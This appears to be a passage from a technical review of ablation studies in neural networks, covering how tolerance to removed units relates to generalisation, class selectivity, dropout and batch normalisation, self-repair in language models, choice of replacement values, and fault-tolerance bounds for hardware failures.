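Shuffled labels force a network to memorise. To test whether tolerance of ablation also varies with generalisation among ordinary networks, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The networks differed in their starting weights, the order of the training images and their learning rate, which the researchers varied to obtain a range of results.

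The five networks with the fewest errors on new images withstood ablation better than the five with the most. Across all 200 networks, a larger area under the ablation curve was associated with better generalisation, but the results formed separate clusters rather than a smooth trend. The paper gives no correlation coefficient for this group.

Its best-known figure is a Spearman correlation of 0.914 between area under the curve and test accuracy, which comes from a different set of 192 CIFAR-10 networks. The set included two networks for each of 96 combinations of settings, such as learning rate and batch size. A Spearman correlation compares rankings and equals 1 when both measures put the networks in the same order.

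Morcos and colleagues then used the area to choose among 48 randomly selected settings. They picked the best one 13% of the time, one of the top five 83% of the time and one of the top ten 98% of the time, compared with about 2%, 10% and 21% for random choice. On average, the chosen network was only one percentage point less accurate than the best available.

These results show that ablation can be used to rank training recipes, but a poor learning rate could reduce both accuracy and tolerance to ablation without either affecting the other. The study therefore provides no evidence that, among agents trained with the same recipe and different seeds, the most tolerant will generalise best.

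#### Later evidence from pruning and arithmetic

Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar relationship by removing weights instead of units. They deleted the smallest weights from trained CIFAR-10 networks, without retraining, until the training loss rose by more than 10%. The networks that could lose the largest share of their weights generalised best. Wider networks could lose a larger share and also made fewer errors on new images.

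Kuhn and colleagues motivate the link with a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the error rates on new and training data. If a network can lose a random share α of its weights without much harm, then with probability 1 − δ the expected gap for the randomly pruned network is at most

√{[(1 − α)‖w‖²/2 + log(m/δ) + log c] / [2(m − 1)]}

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, m is the number of training examples and c is the number of values of α tried. For example, with ‖w‖² = 10,000, m = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and c = 10, the bound is 22 percentage points if α is 0 and 7 points if α is 0.9. For many large networks the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, so Kuhn and colleagues rest their case on the experiments.

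In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) followed one small network, with 256 hidden units, as it moved from memorising to generalising. It learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. After about 1,000 passes through the data, it had begun to answer new sums correctly, but silencing even a small share of its units worsened its performance. By about 1,500 passes, silencing up to 20% of the units had little effect, and performance did not deteriorate badly until about 50% were silenced.

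This fits the earlier findings, but Salah and Yevick measured tolerance only on new sums. In the memorising phase, accuracy on those sums was already close to zero, so silencing units could hardly lower it. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the number of inactive units rose or fell during generalisation, so it is unclear whether the added tolerance came from unused capacity.

Neither study repeats the comparison of unit ablation across many classifiers, so the evidence for the correlation of 0.914 still comes from one architecture and one dataset of small images.

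### Are selective units important?

Some units respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, and researchers have often studied these units to explain what a network does. Morcos and colleagues measured this selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. A score of 1 means that the unit responds to only one class.

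They then silenced units one at a time and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. In the CIFAR-10 networks, selectivity and importance had a correlation of −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. The correlation was only 0.095 in the MNIST network, and selective units were no more important than others in the ImageNet network. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, write that "cat neurons" are no more important than units whose activity is hard to interpret.

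The CIFAR-10 figure combines units from different layers, which may exaggerate the relationship. Early layers were less selective, and damaging them did more harm. Pooling the layers would therefore make selective units look less important even if selectivity had no effect within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship.

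*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that silencing class-selective units did more damage early in training than later, except in the network's last module, where these units remained important throughout.

#### Small overall losses can hide large ones

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) agreed that selectivity is a poor guide to overall accuracy, but argued that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They studied the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet18, trained to recognise ImageNet objects or 365 types of place.

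One unit in AlexNet responded to beds. Silencing it lowered accuracy across all places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on pictures of waterfalls by 50 points. Even a 50-point loss on one of 365 classes lowers the overall average by just 0.14 points, and small gains on other classes can offset it.

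For more than half the units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Taking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect, because with only 200 test images per class, some class will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared units with random directions as a control.

A layer's response to an image can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis for each unit. Zhou and colleagues rotated the axes at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated the axes back. This removes a random direction, which is a mixture of small contributions from many units. Silencing a single unit usually did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a random direction did. It also reduced overall accuracy more, though by a very small margin.

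Removing the most selective units tended to cause the largest losses on a single class, and this relationship held across seeds. Zhou and colleagues trained five AlexNets from different starting weights and used units from three of them to learn how a unit's selectivity predicts which class its removal affects most. The predictions were right for 38% of units in the other two networks, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. A rule about which units matter can therefore apply to other networks even when their individual units differ.

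Several 2026 studies support a link between unit selectivity and damage to particular classes. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), silencing 26 units that an audio model used for both classical music and jazz affected its classification of musical genres, whereas silencing random units had no effect. *UnAct* (2026) makes an image classifier forget a class by damping the channels that respond to it most. These channels' share of the layer's activation was 4.38 times as large for the forgotten class as for the others. That ratio fell to 3.19 and then 2.54 as more classes shared the same 512 channels, so units may specialise less when a layer has more classes to distinguish.

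The effect does not extend to everything that looks specialised. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extracted recognisable features from an aircraft classifier, each of which was a combination of activations. Suppressing any one of eight selected features never changed the predicted aircraft, even on the 50 images that activated that feature most.

Whether a unit behaves like one in another model may be a better guide to its overall importance. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) found 2,672 units in the small language model Pythia-160M, about 7% of those tested, that behaved like units in the separately trained GPT-2. Silencing them hurt the model's predictions far more than silencing the same number of other units from the same layers.

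### One missing unit in a very small classifier

A unit can also matter a great deal for overall accuracy in a small network. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* tested an MNIST classifier that labelled 94.6% of new digits correctly and had hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. The table shows the effect of removing one unit from the first layer.

| Unit silenced | Drop in accuracy, percentage points | Main effect |
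|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Lost over 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 |
| 3 | 25.4 | Gained 5.7 points on the digit 5 despite the overall loss |
| 20 | 14.6 | Misread some 1s, 6s and 9s |
| 19 | 11.6 | Misread mainly 1s |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little change |

Unit 19 was highly specialised, but unit 12, which served many digits, mattered almost four times as much. This result matches the findings of Morcos and colleagues on overall accuracy and those of Zhou and colleagues on individual classes.

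Removing units in pairs revealed some redundancy, even in such a small layer. Removing units 4 and 16 together did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, and the difference was larger than for any other pair. For one pair, the network misread more than half of all 6s only when both units were missing. In another 20 networks with different seeds, the digits 1 and 4 tended to depend on fewer units than 2 did, but the pattern varied considerably between networks.

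The same study removed groups of similar channels from VGG-19, a much larger ImageNet classifier. This did the most damage in two of the later layers. In another layer, removing 25% of the channels did little more damage than removing 10%. Removing similar channels together should remove many close copies at once, so any backups for that layer were probably in less similar channels or in other layers. Alternatively, the network may not have been using the removed channels.

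Width helps explain the contrast between the two classifiers. *Frivolous Units* (2019) found that as networks get wider, a larger share of their units can be removed without much change to the output, and a larger share have activity that equals a weighted sum of other units' activity. The paper calls the second kind redundant, but removing one in an ablation test may still change the output. If unit C always equals A + B, the next layer can do without C only if its weights on A and B are changed to compensate.

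### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit on which its training relied. It cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

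A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α encourages them. For each value, the researchers trained 20 networks with different seeds.

On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, an α of −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Removing about 95% of a CIFAR-10 network's selectivity lowered its accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. In the less selective networks, the most selective combination of units that the researchers could find was also less selective than before, so the networks had not simply moved the same information into combinations of units.

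Networks can therefore classify well with little selectivity. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' findings, because ordinary training still produces selective units, and losing them can damage a network that relies on them. Leavitt and Morcos also cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues in which ablating single units suggested that selectivity was unimportant, but ablating units cumulatively, which can expose redundancy, suggested that it was beneficial.

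Selectivity also affects how well networks tolerate altered images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, found that less selective networks were more robust to natural kinds of corruption but less robust to changes designed to cause misclassification. Neither result measures tolerance of lost units.

### Dropout and batch normalisation

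#### What dropout protects against

Morcos and colleagues expected dropout, which silences a random share of units at each training step, to give a network only limited protection against later ablation. Training with dropout can protect a memorised label by storing it in several units, but it does not favour more copies than the dropout rate requires. Suppose training with 10% dropout stores each label in two units. Dropout silences both about 1% of the time, which does little harm. If an experimenter later silences half the units, the chance of losing both is 25%.

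The test used networks trained on MNIST with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. All of them lost little accuracy until the share of silenced units exceeded the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated quickly, while those trained on true labels were much more tolerant, and about equally so at all three rates. The training dropout rate therefore limits robustness mainly in networks that memorise their labels, and something other than the amount of dropout protected the networks trained on true labels.

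Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, varied the dropout rate separately in training and testing. Their networks also learned to classify MNIST digits with true labels, and the results were averaged over 20 training runs. Networks trained with 10% dropout broke down at about 60% dropout in testing.

Pan and colleagues defined breakdown as the point where additional training data started to increase the test loss. By this measure, the dropout rate in training did matter. With 70% of units silenced in testing, networks needed about 25% dropout in training to avoid breakdown, but those trained with more than about 70% dropout could not learn properly. The difference from Morcos and colleagues' result may be due to the measure, because loss depends on a network's confidence as well as whether its answer is right. Dropout also usually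 scales up the remaining activations to compensate for the missing ones, which ablation does not do.

Dhayalkar (2025), in *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout*, treats dropout as training many overlapping subnetworks and proves that the number that generalise grows exponentially with width, which he calls built-in redundancy. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, show that dropout reduces harmful correlations between hidden units in two-layer networks. Exact copies of a unit would be perfectly correlated, so the two accounts are most compatible if the redundant units overlap only in part.

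#### Why batch normalisation helps more broadly

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread across a batch of training images, then applies a learned scale and offset. Morcos and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation to four trained without it. The networks with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more tolerant of cumulative ablation. Their units were also less selective and carried information about more classes.

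Unlike dropout, batch normalisation does not simulate the loss of a set share of units, so its protection has no obvious cut-off. Morcos and colleagues do not establish how this protection works. It may work by keeping the units' outputs at similar sizes, which makes it harder for a few of them to dominate the next layer.

Zhou and colleagues found that both methods made individual AlexNet units less critical to any one class. Applying 50% dropout to the channels of the fifth convolutional layer greatly reduced the worst losses there. But it also lowered overall accuracy by 2% and made units in the fourth layer more critical, so testing only the fifth layer would have overstated the whole network's robustness.

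These findings may not apply to the agents in earlier experiments. Lillian and colleagues trained their wire-loop agents with dropout, but Meyes and colleagues' pendulum and cart-pole actors used layer normalisation, which rescales values across the units in a layer instead of across a batch of examples. Whether layer normalisation offers the same protection is an open question.

### Does the link carry over to agents?

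No published study appears to relate an agent's tolerance of lost units to its return on unseen levels, in Procgen or any other set of games. To apply the classifier results to policies, researchers would therefore need to find counterparts for a class, a memorised label and test accuracy.

#### A class

The most obvious counterpart to a class label is an action, because a policy chooses among actions as a classifier chooses among labels. But the same action can serve very different purposes. Unit 54 in Norton's Pong agent barely distinguished between actions, yet silencing it lowered the agent's score by 12 points.

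A type of situation is a closer match to Zhou and colleagues' classes. *Understanding RL Vision* examined an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The researchers edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to chosen hazards, then checked which hazards caused it to fail. Its other behaviour did not change. An ablation could have a similarly narrow effect, and the average return would not show which hazard was responsible.

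Failing on one type of input can harm an agent's performance more than a classifier's. A classifier that always fails on one of 365 equally common classes loses at most 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. If an agent meets 100 situations per episode, drawn at random from 365 types, and one type is always fatal, it will fail in 24% of episodes.

#### A memorised label

*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes random rewards as the counterpart of random labels. In some tests, agents memorised the random rewards in their training set perfectly but could not generalise. In others, agents lacked the capacity to memorise the random rewards and learned only from the genuine part of the reward.

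An agent trained with ordinary rewards can also memorise its levels if they never change. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent at the first several, but randomising the order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

However, memorised behaviour need not be fragile. A classifier must store a separate answer for many shuffled images, while some of Norton's Freeway agents pressed "up" throughout and lost almost nothing without their active units. The agents that scored over 33 depended on their active units. In Freeway, therefore, the agents that had learned least tolerated the loss of units best, which is the opposite of the pattern in classifiers.

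#### Test accuracy

Return on unseen levels is the natural counterpart of test accuracy. A common Procgen test is to train an agent on 200 levels and score it on new ones, as in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). Even a large training set may not remove the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) still found a sizeable gap in maze agents trained on 20,000 levels.

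The nearest available experiment alters the agents' inputs instead of their units. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) tested a PPO agent on the Procgen game FruitBot. The agent scored 30.2 on training levels and 26.1 on unseen ones. When an attack changed each pixel by up to 5/255 of its range, the scores fell to 8.8 and 8.5, which removed nearly all the advantage of familiar levels. Training against such attacks made agents more robust on both sets of levels. However, Dai and colleagues found no extra redundancy in robot arms trained with randomised visuals, which is a reason not to treat robustness to altered inputs as a proxy for tolerance of lost units.

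#### A direct test

An experimenter could train agents on 50, 200, 1,000 and 10,000 Procgen levels, with several seeds for each number, and silence random sets of units in every agent. The main measure would be each agent's return on its training levels after ablation, scaled so that 0 is the score from always taking the best single action and 1 is the agent's intact score. If the result from classifiers also holds for these agents, those that keep more of their return should do better on unseen levels. Comparing seeds trained on the same number of levels would show whether the link holds among agents trained in the same way.

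Unlike a classifier, an agent that memorised one route through a level may fail after a single wrong move because it cannot recover, even if the ablation changed very few of its decisions. Tolerance to ablation and generalisation could therefore be correlated in agents for a reason unrelated to how the network stores information. Recording how often each ablation changes the chosen action on a stored set of training observations would help to distinguish the two explanations.

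## Language models that compensate for removed components

Ablating part of a network can leave its output almost unchanged even when that part was important, because other parts may compensate. Researchers have studied this compensation most closely in language models, where they can measure what each component adds to the output before and after an ablation.

### How later layers offset a loss

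A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most language models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block of ordinary units. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components take as input. After the last layer, the model rescales the total and converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

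A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to a logit. An ablation measures its total effect, which also includes the changes it causes in later components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the two effects differ.

1. An attention head normally adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. The experimenter replaces its output, which removes that 0.5.
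2. Later components receive a running total that lacks the head's contribution.
3. Some of them now add more to the correct token's logit, or subtract less from it, which restores 0.3.
4. The logit ends up only 0.2 lower.

Judged by the ablation, the head therefore seems to contribute 0.2, although it contributes 0.5 in normal operation. If a second head contributed 0.3 and no other component compensated for its removal, it would look more important than the first.

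### How much of the loss comes back

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced an entire attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that answer's logit, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model's developers had not used dropout, so compensation does not require training with missing parts.

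Rushing and Nanda replaced single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. Compensation was usually incomplete. Even for the same head, it varied greatly between tokens and could range from almost none to more than the effect that was lost.

Some of it came from the final rescaling, or normalisation, which divides the running total by a measure S of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no other components after it,

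new logit = (S / S′) × (old logit − the head's lost direct effect)

If the old logit is 10, the head supplied 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. On the tokens where each head contributed most, normalisation offset about 30% of that head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda describe this figure as only a rough guide.

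### Opposition already present in the intact network

Compensation might come from backups that switch on when something is missing, or from components that were opposing the missing part all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* supports the second explanation. It studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two units carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these main units in steps and measured how much other units contributed to the verdict. For most of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

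E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when the signal has the value it would have for the opposite verdict. The slope γ is negative for a unit that opposes the main signal.

Suppose a unit has its own value of 0.2 and a slope of −0.5 on the main signal. It contributes −0.3 in the intact model, where the main signal is 1, and 0.2 once that signal is removed. This increase of 0.5 would look like a backup switching on after the ablation, even though the unit follows the same rule throughout.

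Of the 81 units and similar components that the main signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these opposed the signal. The proportion may differ for other components, because the researchers chose ones linked to words for truth and falsity. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. The study does not rule out backups that stay inactive until other components are removed. To find those, *Conditional Co-Ablation* first removes a main group of components, then looks for others whose removal does more damage than before.

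Components also often oppose each other in normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer's output often shifted towards the missing contribution, especially early in the network. This cannot be the only source of compensation, because GPT-2 lacks the pattern and still compensates.

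### Larger models recovered less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the sources of compensation in a task that requires a model to recall a name. For example, if a sentence places Mary and John in a shop and then has John handing someone a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. They silenced attention heads that retrieve the correct name and measured its lead over the other name, in logits:

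H = D − R − B − N

H is the fall in the lead, and D is the direct contribution lost. R is the amount restored when heads that normally suppress the leading answer suppress it less. B is the net response of all other components, and N is the effect of normalisation. Silencing ten heads in GPT-2 XL caused 0.97 logits of compensation, including 0.32 from R and 0.51 from B.

They then compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. To measure how much the responding heads contributed, they also held selected heads at their normal outputs so that those heads could not compensate.

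| Model size (parameters) | Direct contribution removed | Fall in lead | Fall with backup heads held fixed | Fall with backup and suppressing heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model made up for the whole loss and its lead grew slightly, while the largest lost about two thirds of what the silenced heads had supplied. One reason is that the suppressing heads had less suppression to release, which in the intact models equalled about 25% of the lead at 410 million parameters but only 5% at 12 billion. The largest model's backups still helped, since holding them fixed increased the damage by 0.30 logits.

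This result is a reason not to assume that larger networks tolerate damage better. However, it does not show that compensation keeps increasing as networks shrink to the size of a typical control policy. The smallest Pythia model tested has more than 3,000 times as many weights as the actors in Meyes and colleagues' pendulum and cart-pole experiments. Each model size also had only one training run, so differences between seeds could account for some of the variation.

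### What should replace the missing output?

The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a unit in a Pong agent outputs 0 when the ball is on the left and 10 when it is on the right, and each happens half the time. Setting the unit to 0 gives later layers the signal for "left" wherever the ball is. Setting it to the average, 5, favours neither side, but the unit never outputs 5 in normal play. A value from another moment of the game is realistic by itself, but it gives the wrong side half the time and may contradict other units.

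| Replacement value | Assumption | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero is a neutral value | It may shift the next layer's input far from normal or act as a false signal |
| Average | The average carries no information about the current input | It may never occur in the intact network |
| Resampled (the value on another input) | Values from normal operation are safe to substitute | It may supply false information, and results vary with the input chosen |
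| Optimal constant | The least harmful constant shows the cost of losing the information | It may hide damage that a real fault would cause |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. But *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) set attention heads' outputs to zero because, in early tests, replacing them with their averages often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats large effects as evidence only of what happens when a head is removed completely.

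Realistic replacement values can also cause large disturbances. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, resampling from an equal mix of true and false statements either left the main signal almost unchanged or nearly reversed it, depending on the statement drawn. Substituting the average value worked well across the whole dataset, but for some pairs of statements it moved the signal to about five times its normal strength.

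#### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by false or inconsistent information in the replacement value. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant a that changes the model's predictions least:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

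M(x) is the intact model's prediction for input x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two. No replacement that is independent of the current input can do less damage on average than the best constant a. A random replacement is a draw from many constants, so its average damage cannot be lower than the damage from the best one.

Li and Janson tested the method on the same kind of name task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, substituting the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as substituting zero, 33% as much as substituting the average, and 18% as much as resampling. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods was therefore due to spoofing.

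The choice of replacement also changed how the components ranked. Li and Janson compared each method with a reference test that replaced the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this test was 0.59 for replacement with zero, about 0.83 for both the average and resampling, and 0.91 for the optimal constant. The reference test is imperfect because its replacement can still contain information about the original sentence.

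For a policy, an experimenter could replace a unit's output with the constant that changes the action probabilities least on stored observations, then test the policy in whole episodes. The constant might work less well in situations that only the damaged agent encounters. It would also be the wrong choice for predicting the effect of a fault that forces a unit to zero.

#### When the choice matters

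The same components often rank as most important whichever replacement value is used. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested the model's recall of facts. The same group ranked first whether the replacement was zero, the average or values from another input. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), silencing five selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 41% when the replacement was zero and 36% when it was the average, a difference within the variation between test samples.

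The choice of replacement value matters far more when an experimenter keeps a few components and replaces everything else. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that replacing the components a prediction needed with zero, the average or resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of each other. When those components were kept and everything else was replaced, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero and 3% with resampling. Zero did better partly because it also deleted the components that opposed the prediction. The replacement value could therefore matter more than the remaining units at the far end of a cumulative ablation curve.

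Replacing units with their averages is also not always more stable than replacing them with zero. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied 54 reward models, networks that score a language model's responses to provide a reward for training. Results varied much more between models with averages than with zero, so they used zero. Low variation makes a method easier to use, but it does not show that the method isolates the loss of information.

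Tanwar and Atanasova silenced the 10% of units most active on examples of one goal. Accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on helpfulness tasks in models trained to be helpful, and by 12 points on harmlessness tasks in models trained to be harmless. Accuracy on tasks for the other goal often rose, which they interpret as a sign that the silenced units had suppressed that goal.

Another explanation is that the damage made the scores less informative. Guessing between two responses is right 50% of the time. After the ablation, the helpful models' accuracy fell from 96% to 74% on one two-response task and rose from 23% to 35% on another. Both changes are towards 50%, as are most of the others on the helpfulness tasks. An agent that starts out worse than random play could also improve just because an ablation disrupts its behaviour.

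### When a few units matter greatly

Compensation does not protect language models from every small loss. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using one layer's hidden state, the list of numbers that the layer passes on. They gave the name "value neurons" to the 1% of positions in this list that the prediction relied on most.

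The table shows the accuracy of a version of Qwen-2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, with 1% of the positions in a single layer set to zero. The intact model's accuracy was 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons silenced | Random positions silenced | Positions chosen by Wanda, a pruning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
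| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Each of these "neurons" is a position in the residual stream, not a single neuron in a feed-forward layer. Many earlier components can add information to the same position, so setting it to zero can erase all their contributions to it at once. Xu and colleagues also warn that the chosen positions may overlap with those that have unusually large values, which could explain some of the damage.

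Silencing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. Xu and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the positions of these neurons are specific to reward. But answer length could also explain the difference, because a mathematics solution usually needs many more tokens than a recalled fact. A small added risk of error at each step does more harm in a long answer, as it does in a long episode of a game. Testing factual questions that need long answers would help separate the two explanations.

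Removing active units can also greatly reduce performance. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) identified feed-forward units that were active while models read medical papers. Silencing the top 1% of these units reduced performance on medical tasks by 20% on average, silencing the top 5% reduced it by 62.6%, and silencing all of them reduced it by 93%. These results do not establish that the units specialise in medicine, because some may support language in general. Testing the same ablations on non-medical questions would help to distinguish these possibilities.

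Random ablation can miss a model's dependence on a few components. In the Llama model from *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, silencing the five selected heads lowered the mathematics score by 41%, while silencing five random heads lowered it by 6%. If 10 units out of 1,000 are essential, a random 1% sample contains none of them about 90% of the time. An average over random samples estimates the harm from random damage, but it is a poor guide to the most harm that losing the same number of units could cause.

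### Does reinforcement learning change compensation?

Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning or their responses to people. The evidence suggests that much of the compensation is present before reinforcement learning. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found the same response in the four models' base versions, which had only been pretrained. Patrawala and colleagues followed three models through training and found that neighbouring layers began to oppose each other during pretraining.

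*Thinking Sparks!* identified attention heads that take on new roles when developers later train models to reason. Xu and colleagues found that two models trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model had value neurons in many of the same positions. This overlap might come from the base model or from the similar training that followed. The researchers' main silencing tests used models trained by reinforcement learning, so the tests do not show whether the base model depends on the same positions.

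No study appears to have measured how fully the same language model compensates for removed components before and after reinforcement learning. Even that comparison would reveal little about a game-playing agent that learns from reward alone, because the agent's ability to compensate could not have come from pretraining.

### What should carry over to small policies

A small policy has fewer places where compensation can occur. Meyes and colleagues' actors have two hidden layers, so when an experimenter silences a unit in the first, only the second can respond. The second feeds directly into the output, so no later hidden layer can respond to a loss there. These actors have no residual connections, which would let a signal bypass a layer. A first-layer unit therefore has no direct effect on the action, and Rushing and Nanda's comparison of direct and total effects does not apply.

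Opposing signals can produce compensation even in a small policy network. Suppose a first-layer unit drives two second-layer units, one that adds 1 newton to a cart's rightward force and one that subtracts 0.7. Silencing the first-layer unit removes both effects, so the force falls by only 0.3 newtons. Holding the subtracting unit at its normal output while silencing the first-layer unit would reveal the full loss of 1 newton. Gupta and colleagues' method of holding responding heads fixed can therefore work in a small policy. Compensation through normalisation should carry over only to policies with a normalisation step downstream of the damage.

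The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied is a better candidate for the compensation seen in language models, because its network has residual connections. Nobody appears to have tested whether its later layers offset the loss of a cheese-tracking channel.

An agent can also recover through its environment, even if no part of its network compensates. Suppose a controller pushes a cart back towards the centre with 10 newtons of force for every metre it drifts. If a steady wind pushes the cart with 1 newton, the cart settles 10 cm from the centre. If an ablation halves the controller's strength, the cart drifts to 20 cm, where the weaker controller again pushes with 1 newton. On stored observations, the damaged controller would produce only half the correct force, but in operation it would still hold the cart steady.

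## Hardware faults, provable limits and recovery by retraining

How well the remaining units compensate for lost ones varies between networks and even between inputs, so an engineer can't rely on it. For a drone with failing memory, the engineer needs a limit on the damage that holds whichever units are lost. Such limits exist, but they apply to a network's outputs rather than to an agent's performance.

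### A limit that needs only the weights

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, calculated how many units a network can lose, without retraining, before its output error exceeds a chosen amount. In the simplest case, a network has one hidden layer and its output is a weighted sum of the activations:

F(x) = w₁y₁(x) + w₂y₂(x) + … + w_N y_N(x)

Each activation y lies between 0 and 1. When a unit fails silently, its term disappears from the sum. No term is larger than w, the size of the largest outgoing weight, so losing f units shifts the output by at most f × w. If the intact network is already wrong by up to ε′ and the user can accept an error of ε, the network can safely lose

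f ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

units. With a tolerated error of 0.1, an existing error of 0.01 and w = 0.01, it can lose nine. The guarantee covers every input and every choice of nine units, of which a layer of 300 has about 5 × 10^16.

The guarantee is also pessimistic. Nine is the true limit only if the lost units all have the largest weight, push the output the same way and are almost fully active on an input where the intact network is already at its worst. These conditions may never coincide in a real network. One unusually large weight can also make the formula's limit too low. If one unit has a weight of 0.05 and the rest have 0.01, the formula allows only one loss, but adding up the five largest weights shows that the network can safely lose any five units (0.05 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.09).

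Adding units increases the number a network can lose, but not necessarily the share. Suppose an engineer replaces each unit with ten copies, each with a tenth of the original outgoing weight. The output stays the same and the network can now lose 90 units, but the layer is also ten times as large.

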